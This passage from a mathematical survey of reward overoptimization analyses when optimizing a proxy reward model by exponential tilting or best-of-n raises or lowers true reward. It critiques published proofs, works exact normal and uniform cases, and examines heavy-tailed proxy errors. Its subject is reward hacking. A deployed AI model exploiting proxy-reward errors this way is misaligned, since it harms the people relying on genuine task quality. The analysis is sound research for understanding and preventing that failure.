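| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| 7.5 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 12.5 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

The gold curve rises, falls and rises again, so it has two interior extrema. The crossing theorem allows this. At c = 0.5, m − c and G − c each change sign three times.

The error is in how the proof uses Karlin's theorem. If f(θ) is the expected true reward and ψ(u, θ) is the derivative of the log density, then f′(θ) is the average of V·ψ. Khalaf and colleagues fix θ and note that ψ changes sign once, from negative to positive, as the score increases. Since they take V to be nonnegative, V·ψ also changes sign at most once. They conclude from Karlin's theorem that f′ changes sign at most once as θ varies.

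Karlin's theorem requires a function of the score that doesn't change with θ. Here the function is V·ψ, and the zero of ψ moves as θ changes. Fixing ψ at its form for one value θ₀ makes the theorem applicable, but the resulting average equals f′ only at θ₀ and can't be used to find the sign of f′ elsewhere. Assuming V is nonnegative doesn't help either, because adding a constant to V leaves f′ unchanged.

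The extreme base probabilities in the counterexample only make the swings in average true reward, G, large. With base probabilities proportional to 1, e^−2, e^−6 and e^−12 and mean true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, the highest score comes up about five times in a million outputs. G is 0.12, 0.58, 0.42 and 0.88 at λ = 0, 3, 5 and 8.

The theorem also fails for best-of-n on this second example, with larger swings in true reward. Expected true reward is 0.12 for a single draw, 0.92 for n = 30, 0.03 for n = 5,000 and 0.995 for n = 1,000,000. Khalaf and colleagues use scores distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, but the theorem fails for such scores too. Replacing each score by its rank, with ties broken at random, gives uniform scores and the same four values.

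The conclusion still holds for regression curves that are monotone or have a single peak or valley. Proving it requires a stronger assumption about the family of distributions than the one Khalaf and colleagues make, which covers only two-by-two determinants. Karlin's theorem also requires the three-by-three determinants to be nonnegative to preserve the two sign changes of a single-peaked curve. Exponential tilts and best-of-n meet this requirement. In Khalaf and colleagues' synthetic experiment, the proxy agreed with true reward except among its highest scores, where the relationship reversed, so m had a single peak and the conclusion was correct.

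The difference matters for choosing a tilting strength. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the point where the covariance is zero. They justify this search by claiming that true reward has at most one peak. In the counterexample with e^−30, the covariance is zero near λ = 7.5, a local peak, and again near λ = 12.1, where true reward is only 0.20. A root-finding method could return either point, but true reward is highest at the largest λ. Khalaf and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 slides repeat the claim of at most one extremum without adding a condition on the regression curve.

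Khalaf and colleagues also give a table for telling the four regimes apart by the slope of m at each end of the score range. If m rises at the bottom and falls at the top, for instance, the table predicts reward hacking. Test this with scores distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 and

m(u) = 1 − (u − 0.1)².

The slope of m is 0.2 at the bottom and −1.8 at the top, so true reward should rise and then fall. But m rises only over the lowest tenth of the scores, and the starting covariance is

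Cov0(m(U), U) = −(1/12 − 0.2/12) = −1/15.

True reward falls from the start, and it keeps falling from 0.76 toward 0.19 because m is single-peaked. Under best-of-n, true reward also falls immediately, from 0.76 with one draw to 0.62 with two.

The lemma behind the table assumes that nearly all the probability lies close to the bottom score at the lower end of the parameter's range. The base policy doesn't meet this condition, because here it spreads its outputs evenly over the whole range of scores. The condition holds only as λ goes to minus infinity, where tilting favors the worst-scoring outputs. When extended to negative λ, the gold curve rises and then falls, as the table predicts, but it peaks near λ = −20, well before training starts at λ = 0. The covariance under the base policy, not the slope of m at the bottom of the range of scores, gives the correct starting direction.

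The slopes at the ends also don't show whether m dips in between. If m rises at both ends, the table predicts steady improvement, even if m has a deep dip in the middle.

### Turning points under best-of-n

Best-of-n depends on the proxy only through the order in which it ranks outputs. Let r be the fraction of base outputs that score below a given output, and let Q(r) be the mean true reward of outputs at rank r. Q is the regression curve m with its horizontal axis stretched, so it has the same peaks and valleys. Expected true reward after n draws is

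V_n = ∫ Q(r)·n·r^(n−1) dr,

with the integral running from 0 to 1.

Gui and colleagues calculate what one more draw contributes. It changes the result only if it beats the best output so far. For any rank r, the probability that the first n draws all fall below r is rⁿ, and the probability that the next one lands above it is 1 − r. The new draw then gains or loses whatever Q does between the two ranks, so

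V_(n+1) − V_n = ∫ rⁿ·(1 − r) dQ(r),

where dQ(r) is the change in Q over a tiny step in rank. The weight rⁿ·(1 − r) is greatest at r = n/(n+1). After 99 draws, the value of the hundredth therefore depends mainly on how Q behaves around the top percentile.

These weights are totally positive because rⁿ equals exp(n·log r). Gui and colleagues conclude that the successive gains change sign no more often than Q, the regression over ranks, changes direction, so the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than Q. Their theorem limits the number of turning points, not just the number of times the curve crosses a given level, because it applies the sign-change rule to the changes in Q. The slope of the tilted policy's gold curve is also a weighted sum of changes in m, but its weights depend on the average proxy reward Ū, which changes with λ. The best-of-n proof therefore doesn't directly apply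 to the tilted policy.

For a single-peaked Q, they give a more direct argument. Let r* be the rank where Q peaks, and divide the gain from the next draw by (r*)ⁿ. As n grows, the positive part, from ranks below r*, shrinks or stays level, while the negative part, from ranks above r*, grows or stays level. So once another draw stops helping, no later draw will help. A developer who knows that Q is single-peaked can therefore find the best n overall by stopping at the first n where the next draw has no positive expected gain.

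A single-peaked m thus gives a curve that never falls and then rises again under either method, though the two curves may start in opposite directions. The first extra draw in best-of-n changes expected true reward by twice the covariance between true reward and rank, whereas the initial slope under tilting is the covariance between true reward and the score. Suppose 49.5% of outputs score 0, 49.5% score 1, and 1% score 1,000. Outputs that score 1 have a true reward of 1, and all others have a true reward of 0. Best-of-2 raises expected true reward from 0.495 to 0.735, but even the slightest tilt lowers it, because the scores of 1,000 make the covariance with the score negative.

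Averaging over prompts is also easier with best-of-n than with the exact tilt. Best-of-n gives each rank the same weight for every prompt, so one can average the prompts' regressions at each rank and apply the theorem to the averaged curve. Gui and colleagues caution that this curve may have more turning points than any single prompt's curve, for instance if easy prompts peak at low ranks and hard ones at high ranks. With the exact tilt, each prompt has its own normalizing factor Z, so a pooled regression curve doesn't determine the average gold curve.

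The theorem allows the curve to turn at any n, however large, so a rise so far doesn't guarantee that the curve will keep rising. Gui and colleagues show that if two regressions agree except in the top fraction δ of ranks, their best-of-n values differ by at most nδ times the range of true reward. A fault confined to the top one in 100,000 outputs can therefore change the best-of-100 value by at most 0.1% of that range, but at n = 100,000 the same fault can determine most of the outcome.

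## What do the curves look like in cases that can be solved exactly?

Under an exact tilt, the effect of a small fault in the regression curve m depends on the distribution of proxy scores under the base policy. The gold curve G can be worked out by hand when that distribution is normal or uniform. Narrow dips in m barely affect G if the scores are normal, but if they are uniform, the behavior of m at the very highest scores eventually determines G.

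### Normal proxy scores

Suppose the base policy's proxy scores for a prompt follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their density is proportional to exp(−(u−μ)²/(2σ²)). Tilting multiplies it by exp(λu), and completing the square in the exponent gives

−(u−μ)²/(2σ²) + λu = −(u−μ−λσ²)²/(2σ²) + constant.

The tilted scores are therefore normal too. Their standard deviation is still σ, and their mean has risen by s = λσ². Since the variance never changes, adding up dKL/dλ = λσ² from zero gives

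KL = λ²σ²/2 = s²/(2σ²).

Moving the average score up by one standard deviation costs half a nat, and moving it up by five costs 12.5 nats.

The gold curve is the average of m over this shifted bell curve. As a function of s,

G(s) = E[m(μ + s + σX)],

where X is a standard normal variable. This is a one-dimensional version of the Gaussian blur in photo-editing software: each value of m is replaced by a weighted average of its neighbors, mostly those within a distance σ or so.

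Blurring removes fine detail. A ripple in m that repeats every 10σ keeps 82% of its height in the gold curve, one that repeats every 2σ keeps 0.7%, and one that repeats every σ keeps less than three billionths. A bell-shaped dip of depth D and width w becomes a wider dip of depth D·w/√(w² + σ²). For example, if σ = 1 and m rises with slope 1 except for a dip of depth 1 and width 0.1, m's slope reaches about −5 on the way into the dip, but the gold curve's slope never drops below 0.94. The dip would have to be about 17 units deep before true reward fell.

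The same formula gives the slope of the gold curve. For normal scores, the weights on the slopes of m are simply the tilted density, so

dG/ds = E_λ[m′(U)].

True reward peaks when the average slope of m across the tilted policy's outputs is zero. If m rises with slope 1 up to a breakpoint and then falls with slope −k, this happens when a fraction 1/(1+k) of outputs score above the breakpoint. When k = 9, true reward starts to decline once 10% of outputs are above the breakpoint, while the average proxy score is still 1.28σ below it.

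### A straight, a saturating and a curved regression

If m(u) = a + b(u−μ), blurring has no effect on it, and true reward gains

bs = bσ·√(2·KL).

The square-root law is exact here at every KL divergence, whereas for a general tilt it holds only near the origin. If b > 0, the gain grows without bound, but each further unit of gain requires more nats than the last.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the square-root law for a normal reward from a more general identity. For any exact tilt, the gain in proxy reward is β times the sum of the KL divergence of the tilted policy from the base policy and the KL divergence of the base policy from the tilted one. With normal scores, both divergences equal s²/(2σ²). Since β = σ²/s, the gain is s, as expected.

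No other method could do better on the proxy at the same KL, because this gain equals the upper limit that Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves for rewards with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². Similarly, if V is normal, no policy can gain more than sd(V)·√(2·KL) in true reward. If the proxy is also normal and average true reward is linear in the proxy score, tilting toward the proxy gains exactly ρ times that limit, where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards.

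For a regression that levels off, let the true reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the chance of a correct answer be

m(u) = Φ((u − u₀)/w),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is an S-shaped curve that passes ½ at u₀ and approaches 1. Blurring widens it and leaves its form alone:

G(s) = Φ((μ + s − u₀)/√(w² + σ²)).

For a regression that turns down, add a quadratic term: m(u) = a + b(u−μ) − c(u−μ)², with b and c positive. The average of (U−μ)² under the tilted policy is s² + σ². The σ² part lowers the whole gold curve equally, including its starting point, so the gain is

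bs − cs².

Here are all three with μ = 0 and σ = 1. The straight line has slope 1, the S-curve has u₀ = 2 and w = 1, and the quadratic has b = 1 and c = 0.1.

| Shift s | KL coefficient β | KL divergence (nats) | Gain, straight | Gain, saturating | Gain, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.68 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 5 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
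| 7 | 0.14 | 24.5 | 7 | 0.92 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0.92 | 0 |

In the quadratic case, true reward peaks at 12.5 nats, when the average proxy score reaches the peak of m, and falls back to its starting value by 50 nats. This decline would be almost impossible to predict from samples of the base policy. Only about one output in 3.5 million scores above the peak of m, and if outputs with equal proxy scores have equal true rewards, the correlation between proxy score and true reward is 0.99.

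A plateau can also come from a shortage of data. In the theory that Aouad and colleagues put behind their scaling law, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. The policy knows about these rewards only through M pairwise comparisons, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses relevant. They prove that no policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain more than

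σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first part of the minimum is the usual square-root law. The second part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. As far as we can tell from the data, every other response has an average true reward, so choosing it gains nothing. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01 (a value made up for illustration), the limit stops rising at 8.7 nats.

The proof that a policy can come within a constant factor of this limit uses a proxy that scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Responses that score u then have an average true reward of u, so m is a rising straight line and true reward can't fall. True reward levels off because the proxy has a highest score. A shortage of comparisons alone therefore explains a plateau, but a decline also requires scores that are wrong on average.

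### Comparison with Gao and colleagues' formulas

Gao and colleagues expressed their fits in terms of d, the square root of KL divergence. For normal scores s = √2·σd, so the quadratic regression's gain becomes

√2·σb·d − 2cσ²·d².

This is the form d(α − βd) that they fitted to best-of-n, with α = √2·σb and fitted β = 2cσ². On this reading, α measures how steeply true reward rises with the proxy score around the base policy's average, and the fitted β measures how strongly the regression curves.

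The derivation is for an exact tilt, and best-of-n is a different policy. It narrows the distribution of scores as well as moving it. For this regression the difference turns out to be small:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain under best-of-n | Gain under the tilt at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 2.54 | 2.47 |

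The KL divergences come from the formula log n − (n−1)/n. Mroueh shows that this formula is exact when scores are continuous and no two outputs have the same score, and that it is an upper bound under weaker conditions, which allow ties. If a model often repeats the same answer, the true KL divergence is smaller than the formula's value.

Gao and colleagues' curves are averages over prompts. If each prompt has normal scores and a quadratic regression, but b, c and σ differ between prompts, then at a common tilting strength λ the average gain is λ·avg(bσ²) − λ²·avg(cσ⁴) and the average KL divergence is λ²·avg(σ²)/2. The average gain is therefore still a parabola in d. Because σ is raised to the fourth power, the prompts on which proxy scores vary most have far more influence on the decline than the others.

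So a quadratic regression would produce the best-of-n formula, but a good fit doesn't prove that the regression is quadratic. The shape of the score distribution can also bend the curve. If proxy scores have skewness γ, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a normal distribution, and m is a straight line, then for small KL divergence the gain is approximately

bσ·(x + γx²/6), with x = √(2·KL).

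Negative skewness, meaning a longer tail of low scores than of high ones, therefore produces a downward bend in d² even though m is a straight line. Aouad and colleagues looked at the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and all four distributions had negative skewness, between −0.22 and −0.75. If a proxy's scores were distributed like the most skewed of these, the gain at half a nat would be about a tenth lower than for normally distributed scores.

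Gao and colleagues' proxy scores show some of this effect. Under best-of-n, the scores fell slightly below a straight line in d at high KL divergence. Normally distributed scores would curve slightly the other way, which suggests that the real scores had a thinner upper tail than a normal distribution. But when Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to the proxy scores, β was much lower than for the gold scores. Most of the bend in the gold curve must therefore come from the regression. All of the decline must come from it, because true reward cannot fall under any distribution of scores if m rises throughout.

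The reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), has an infinite slope at the origin, but an exact tilt with finite variances starts with a slope of √2·ρ·sd(V), so the formula can't describe an exact tilt there. Mroueh's bound rules out an infinite slope for any policy, as long as true reward has no heavier tails than a normal distribution.

Farther out, one can ask which regression would produce the logarithmic formula. At high scores m bends slowly enough that blurring hardly changes it, so m(μ + s) is approximately the formula itself with d = s/(√2·σ). Its slope is then

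m′(μ + s) ≈ (β/(√2·σ))·log(s*/s),

where s* is the shift at which true reward peaks and β is again the fitted number. Choose α = 1.60 and β = 0.71, so that with σ = 1 the peak has the same height and position as in the quadratic example.

| Shift s | Slope of m, quadratic | Slope of m, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −0.35 |
| 20 | −3 | −0.69 |
| 40 | −7 | −1.04 |

Each doubling of the shift makes the logarithmic regression steeper by the same 0.35, so over any short range of high scores it looks like a downward-sloping straight line. True reward falls back to its starting value at e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak (92 nats in this example), compared with four times (50 nats) for the parabola.

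The regression may be much the same for reinforcement learning as for best-of-n, and the logarithm may instead reflect how the training algorithm used KL divergence. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy add KL divergence without affecting either reward, and their reinforcement learning runs used far more KL divergence than best-of-n did. An exact tilt makes no such changes. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, which leaves out KL divergence, the two methods' curves looked more alike.

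### Uniform proxy scores

Zhang and colleagues start from a proxy that depends only on true reward, U = f(V), where f represents the proxy's mistakes. If f is the identity, the proxy makes none. In Proposition 1, they substitute f(V) for U in the formulas for the true reward and KL divergence of an exact tilt. They also calculate the win rate, which is the probability that an output of the tilted policy is better than one from the base policy, by averaging each output's rank among base outputs instead of its true reward.

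Theorem 1 adds the assumption that both rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy. Average true reward and win rate are now the same number, and the KL divergence becomes

KL = λŪ − log((exp(λ) − 1)/λ), with Ū = 1/(1 − exp(−λ)) − 1/λ,

where Ū is the average proxy score under the tilted policy. The function f has dropped out. A perfect proxy and a completely reversed one move the policy equally far at each tilting strength, because KL divergence depends only on how often each proxy score occurs. The proxies differ only in how much true reward they buy, which makes them easy to compare.

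Suppose a proxy ranks the bottom half of outputs correctly but the top half in reverse. Its regression is m(u) = u up to u = 0.5 and m(u) = 1.5 − u above that. The regression jumps from 0.5 to 1 at u = 0.5, because the best outputs get the lowest scores in the upper half, and then falls back to 0.5 at u = 1. The opposite case is a proxy that ranks the top half correctly and the bottom half in reverse.

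| Tilting strength λ | KL divergence (nats) | G, no errors | G, top half reversed | G, bottom half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 4.5 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Both faulty proxies have a correlation of 0.75 with true reward on samples from the base policy, and the two gold curves start with the same slope. With the top half reversed, true reward peaks at about 0.63 near λ = 4.5 and then falls back toward 0.5. With the bottom half reversed, true reward keeps rising and by λ = 10 is almost indistinguishable from the curve for a perfect proxy.

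Tilting shifts a normal distribution without changing its width, so the gold curve always averages m over a range of the same width. A uniform distribution has a maximum score, and tilting concentrates the policy near it. For large λ, the average score is 1/λ below the maximum and the KL divergence is about log λ − 1. The gold curve therefore averages m over a narrower range as λ grows, while the KL divergence rises slowly. A fault in the top 1% of scores hardly matters at λ = 5 but affects most outputs at λ = 100, where the KL divergence is only 3.6 nats.

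This crowding also explains how a proxy can be wrong about most outputs and still produce high true reward when λ is large. If the proxy scores only the top 10% of outputs correctly and reverses the order of the rest, true reward first drops from 0.50 to about 0.45 near λ = 2.5. It then rises to 0.84 at λ = 20 and 0.97 at λ = 50, where a perfect proxy would give 0.98.

A proxy can rank the best outputs correctly against each other and still guide training badly if it scores bad outputs above them. Suppose a proxy ranks the best 99% of outputs in the right order but places the worst 1% above them all. This proxy also fits the theorem's assumptions, and its correlation with true reward is 0.94. As λ increases, true reward rises to 0.82 near λ = 10.5, falls back to 0.5 by λ ≈ 68, and ends at about 0.01. That is far worse than the result of reversing the top half, because optimizing a proxy that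 only reorders the top half still selects outputs from the top half. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurately ranking and distinguishing high-quality outputs is enough for a proxy to guide training well. This holds in their examples because the best outputs get their correct scores, so nothing else can score above them.

The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. When f is one-to-one, two equally good answers must get the same proxy score, even if one is longer. When both rewards are uniform, m can only rearrange the values between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore excludes a weak proxy whose average true reward rises from 0.4 at the lowest scores to 0.6 at the highest, although the central formula covers it.

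Zhang and colleagues defend the uniform distribution by arguing that the policy with the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence is a tilt by rank, and ranks are uniform. Training on a reward model's raw scores tilts by those scores instead, and their distribution may have a long upper tail. If m approaches a limit at high proxy scores, the gold curve still ends at that limit, but the tilting strength and KL divergence at which it peaks can be quite different from those in the uniform case.

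## How does the proxy's error bend the regression?

The proxy's error, X = U − V, is the proxy reward minus the true reward, and it determines the shape of the regression curve m. The error varies between outputs, so it has a distribution under the base policy. The gold curve G depends on how the error is distributed at each level of true reward.

### Errors unrelated to true reward

The simplest assumption is that X is independent of V, so that knowing how good an output is tells us nothing about how far the proxy overrates it. Assume also that E0[exp(λV)] and E0[exp(λX)] are finite for every λ, as they are whenever rewards are bounded. Since exp(λU) = exp(λV)·exp(λX), and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, the central formula becomes

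G(λ) = E0[V·exp(λV)]·E0[exp(λX)] / (E0[exp(λV)]·E0[exp(λX)]) = E0[V·exp(λV)] / E0[exp(λV)].

The error cancels, so at each tilting strength the policy has the same expected true reward as if it had been tilted toward the true reward. The slope of the gold curve is Var_λ(V), so true reward never falls as tilting gets stronger, however large, skewed or biased the errors are. This also holds for an average over prompts at a common λ, even if the errors are much larger on some prompts than on others.

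Independent errors do make the improvement more expensive. Tilting leaves V and X independent, so the KL divergence is the sum of two parts, one for the shift in V and one for the shift in X. The second part buys nothing. In terms of the fitted slope b(λ), which determines how much true reward an extra nat adds,

b(λ) = Var_λ(V) / (Var_λ(V) + Var_λ(X)).

If the true reward and the error are both normal and the error has three times the variance of the true reward, any given gain in true reward requires four times as many nats of KL divergence as it would with a perfect proxy.

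### When does the regression rise?

The regression curve m can fall even when the errors are independent and the gold curve doesn't. An output with proxy reward u and true reward v has an error of u − v. Write p for the density of the error. Among outputs that score u, the odds of a true reward v against a lower one v′ are the base odds multiplied by

p(u − v) / p(u − v′).

If this ratio never falls as u rises, a higher score always shifts the odds toward higher true reward, and m never falls. As Saumard and Wellner (2014) review in *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, the ratio is nondecreasing for every pair v > v′ exactly when p is log-concave, meaning that the slope of log p never increases. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that m then never falls, whatever the distribution of true reward. Normal, exponential, uniform and logistic densities are log-concave,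 while Pareto and Cauchy densities, which have much heavier tails, aren't.

For normal errors with variance σ², Gui and colleagues give the slope as m′(u) = Var(V | U = u)/σ². They also prove a converse: for any error density that isn't log-concave, there is a true reward with only two possible values for which m decreases somewhere.

If the true reward also has a log-concave density, the same argument works with V and X swapped. The average error then also rises with the score, so the slope of m lies between 0 and 1, and each extra point of proxy reward is, on average, part true reward and part error.

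### A regression that falls under a gold curve that doesn't

Suppose true reward is standard normal and the proxy score equals it, except that a bug unrelated to quality adds 10 points to a random 1% of outputs. Even with a little noise to smooth it, the error's density has two separate peaks, so it isn't log-concave.

Up to a score of about 5, nearly all outputs have no bonus, so m(u) is close to u. Above about 6, nearly all have the bonus, so m(u) is close to u − 10. The regression rises to 4.9 at a score of 5.0, falls to −4.0 at 5.9 and then rises again. But the errors are independent of V, so the gold curve is G(λ) = λ, the same as for a perfect proxy. A regression that never falls is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a gold curve that never falls.

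The tilt multiplies the odds of a bonus output by exp(10λ), which moves the policy across the drop in m. This increases the KL divergence but doesn't lower the average true reward, because at every λ the outputs with the bonus and those without it both average a true reward of λ.

| True reward G = λ | Share of outputs with the bonus | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true reward per extra nat |
|---|---|---|---|
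| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 3.4 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 5.1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 6.6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 9.1 | 0.33 |

The first 0.3 of true reward takes 0.38 nats of KL divergence, and the next 0.3 takes another 3.0. Without the bug, the full 0.6 would take 0.18 nats. A developer who plotted true reward against KL divergence and stopped at 3 nats would probably conclude that true reward had leveled off. But once almost every output has the bonus, additional KL divergence raises quality again and the curve steepens.

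On the same data, expected true reward does fall under best-of-n. It rises to 1.54 at n = 25, drops to 0.82 near n = 230, and returns to 1.5 only around n = 1,000. At n = 230, an average of 2.3 draws have the bonus, and best-of-n almost always picks one of them if there are any. It then picks the best of two or three outputs and rejects the best of the other 228, which has a true reward of about 2.8. The tilt selects for quality equally hard within both groups, while best-of-n selects much harder within the larger group and then discards that group's best output.

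Best-of-n can achieve a higher true reward than the tilt at equal KL divergence, even though its curve falls. At n = 25, best-of-n uses 2.3 nats, and the tilt achieves a true reward of only 0.50 at that KL divergence. Even at its low point near n = 230, best-of-n is slightly ahead at equal KL divergence, 0.82 to 0.75. It benefits from ignoring the size of the bonus, because it only ranks the proxy scores, and a 10-point lead counts no more than a narrow one.

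### What an extreme score reveals

At very high scores, m depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose the true reward is 1 (good) or 0 (bad) with equal probability, and the error is independent of it with density p. The odds that an output scoring u is good are then p(u − 1)/p(u), because a good output reaches that score with an error of u − 1 and a bad one with an error of u.

| Error distribution | p(u − 1)/p(u) at high scores | Limit of m | Exact tilt |
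|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | exp(u − ½), grows without limit | 1 | exists for every λ |
| Laplace, scale 1 | e ≈ 2.72 | 0.73 | exists only for λ < 1 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | approaches 1 | 0.5 | exists for no λ > 0 |

With normal errors, the larger an error is, the less likely it is compared with an error one point smaller, so an extreme score is almost conclusive evidence of high true reward. With Student-t errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so the score stops being informative at the extremes and m, the average true reward at a given score, returns to the base average. In this case m peaks at 0.76 at a score of 2.3, then falls to 0.60 at a score of 10 and 0.51 at 100.

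Gui and colleagues prove the general version, which they call the hazard trichotomy, for any bounded true reward. Let ψ(t) be the rate at which log p decreases at t, and suppose ψ(t) approaches a limit λ* as t grows. Crediting an output with one more point of true reward saves one point of error, and this makes the explanation about exp(λ*) times as likely. At extreme scores the distribution of V is therefore the base distribution tilted by exp(λ*V), and m approaches its mean:

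- if λ* is infinite, as for normal errors, m approaches the highest possible true reward
- if λ* is positive and finite, as for Laplace errors with scale b, where λ* = 1/b, m levels off between the base average and the maximum
- if λ* = 0, as for Student-t, Pareto and log-normal errors, m returns to the base average.

This statement about m also applies to any method that ends up selecting from the highest scores. In the Laplace case, the exact tilt exists only for λ < 1/b. As λ approaches 1/b, KL divergence grows without limit while G approaches the same ceiling as m.

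*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had earlier worked out several cases for threshold selection, which keeps only the outputs that score above a threshold t. The expected true reward is then the average of m over scores above t. The paper takes true reward to be uniform between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the average true reward of the selected outputs rises as t increases and then stays exactly constant. For errors with a mean of 0.2, the paper's formula gives a constant value of 0.81, as does the trichotomy with λ* = 5.

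With power-law errors, true reward first rises and then falls back to the base average. This happened in their calculations even when the standard deviation of the error was 1/256 of that of the true reward. They attribute the fall to the fact that when a power-law error is known to exceed x, the expected excess is proportional to x. A bad output needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, so it tends to overshoot by more. This makes the correlation between proxy and true reward negative among the selected outputs.

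Their numerical results for log-normal errors suggested a stranger curve, with true reward rising, falling and then rising to a new high, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. The trichotomy implies that the last rise cannot continue, because m must return to the base average.

If true reward can take extreme values, the result depends on whether true reward or the proxy's error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both follow power laws and true reward has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and true reward among the selected outputs approaches 1.

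The tail also largely determines where the peak lies. For Student-t errors and a true reward of 0 or 1 with equal odds, Gui and colleagues calculated that best-of-n peaks at n = 5 with 1 degree of freedom, n = 11 with 3, and n of about 23 with 5. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed these values of n, but it lowered the peak.

### Heavy tails and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso's theorems

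A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the normalizer Z = E0[exp(λU)] is infinite for every positive λ, so there is no tilted policy and the KL-penalized objective has no maximum at any KL coefficient.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a KL penalty can still guarantee. Its theorems concern different ways of choosing a policy, and a conclusion about one doesn't automatically hold for another.

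| Theorem | How the policy is chosen | Error | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | some policy with very small KL divergence | heavy-tailed | need not improve |
| 4 | the exact tilt as β → 0 | light-tailed, independent | grows without limit |
| 5 | outputs above a threshold | heavy-tailed, independent | returns to the base average |
| 6 | outputs above a threshold | very light-tailed, independent | grows without limit |

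If a heavy-tailed distribution has a finite mean, another distribution can have a mean as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the first as small as one likes (Theorem 1). The construction raises the total probability of all outcomes above some high value t to c/t. Those outcomes average more than t, so the mean rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·log(1/P(X > t)), which approaches zero as t grows because the tail is heavy.

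For example, suppose the probability that the proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds 15 to the mean and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above a million from 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000 also adds 15, but requires only 0.0003 nats.

Theorem 3 extends this result to a model that writes one token at a time. If true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base policy can barely change it (Theorem 2), so proxy reward rises sharply while true reward stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They show that such policies exist, but note that many other kinds of policy also score well. Which kind a training run finds depends on its dynamics, and they think KL divergence would more likely grow too, in which case true reward might also rise.

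Theorem 4 covers the exact tilt. It assumes that U = V + X, where V and X are both light-tailed and V is unbounded. The surrounding text adds that V and X are independent. The theorem concludes that expected true reward goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The last line of the printed proof is circular because it assumes that the limit is infinite. The factorization gives a valid proof, because G(λ) is the mean of V tilted by exp(λV), which grows without limit when V has no upper bound.

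But the theorem requires every exponential moment to be finite, which "light-tailed" doesn't guarantee if it only means "not heavy-tailed". For example, suppose V is standard normal and the error is Laplace with scale 1. Both are light-tailed by that definition, and G(λ) = λ for λ < 1. But no optimal policy exists for β ≤ 1, so true reward never exceeds 1.

Theorems 5 and 6 concern threshold selection. Theorem 5 requires the error to be subexponential and true reward to have a sufficiently lighter tail. Subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is huge. Under these conditions, an output above a very high threshold almost certainly exceeds it because of its error alone, so its true reward is distributed much as before selection. Theorem 6 requires the chance of an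 error above t + 1 to become negligible relative to the chance of one above t as t grows. This holds for normal errors but not for exponential ones.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with independent errors, for n up to 65,536. With normal errors, true reward rose throughout. In five of the six combinations with log-normal or Student-t errors, it peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined.

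### Heavy tails when rewards are bounded

A language model with a limited output length can produce only finitely many texts, so its proxy rewards are bounded and the exact tilt exists. When the errors are also independent of true reward, the gold curve never falls, even if the errors closely follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to their bound.

This can hold even when the regression returns to the base average. Suppose we cut off the Student-t errors in the table above at 1,000 in either direction. The regression still declines from 0.76 to about 0.5 over most of the range, but scores between 1,000 and 1,001 can only come from good outputs, so m jumps to 1 at the top. The regression is another sawtooth, but G(λ) = exp(λ)/(1 + exp(λ)) rises throughout.

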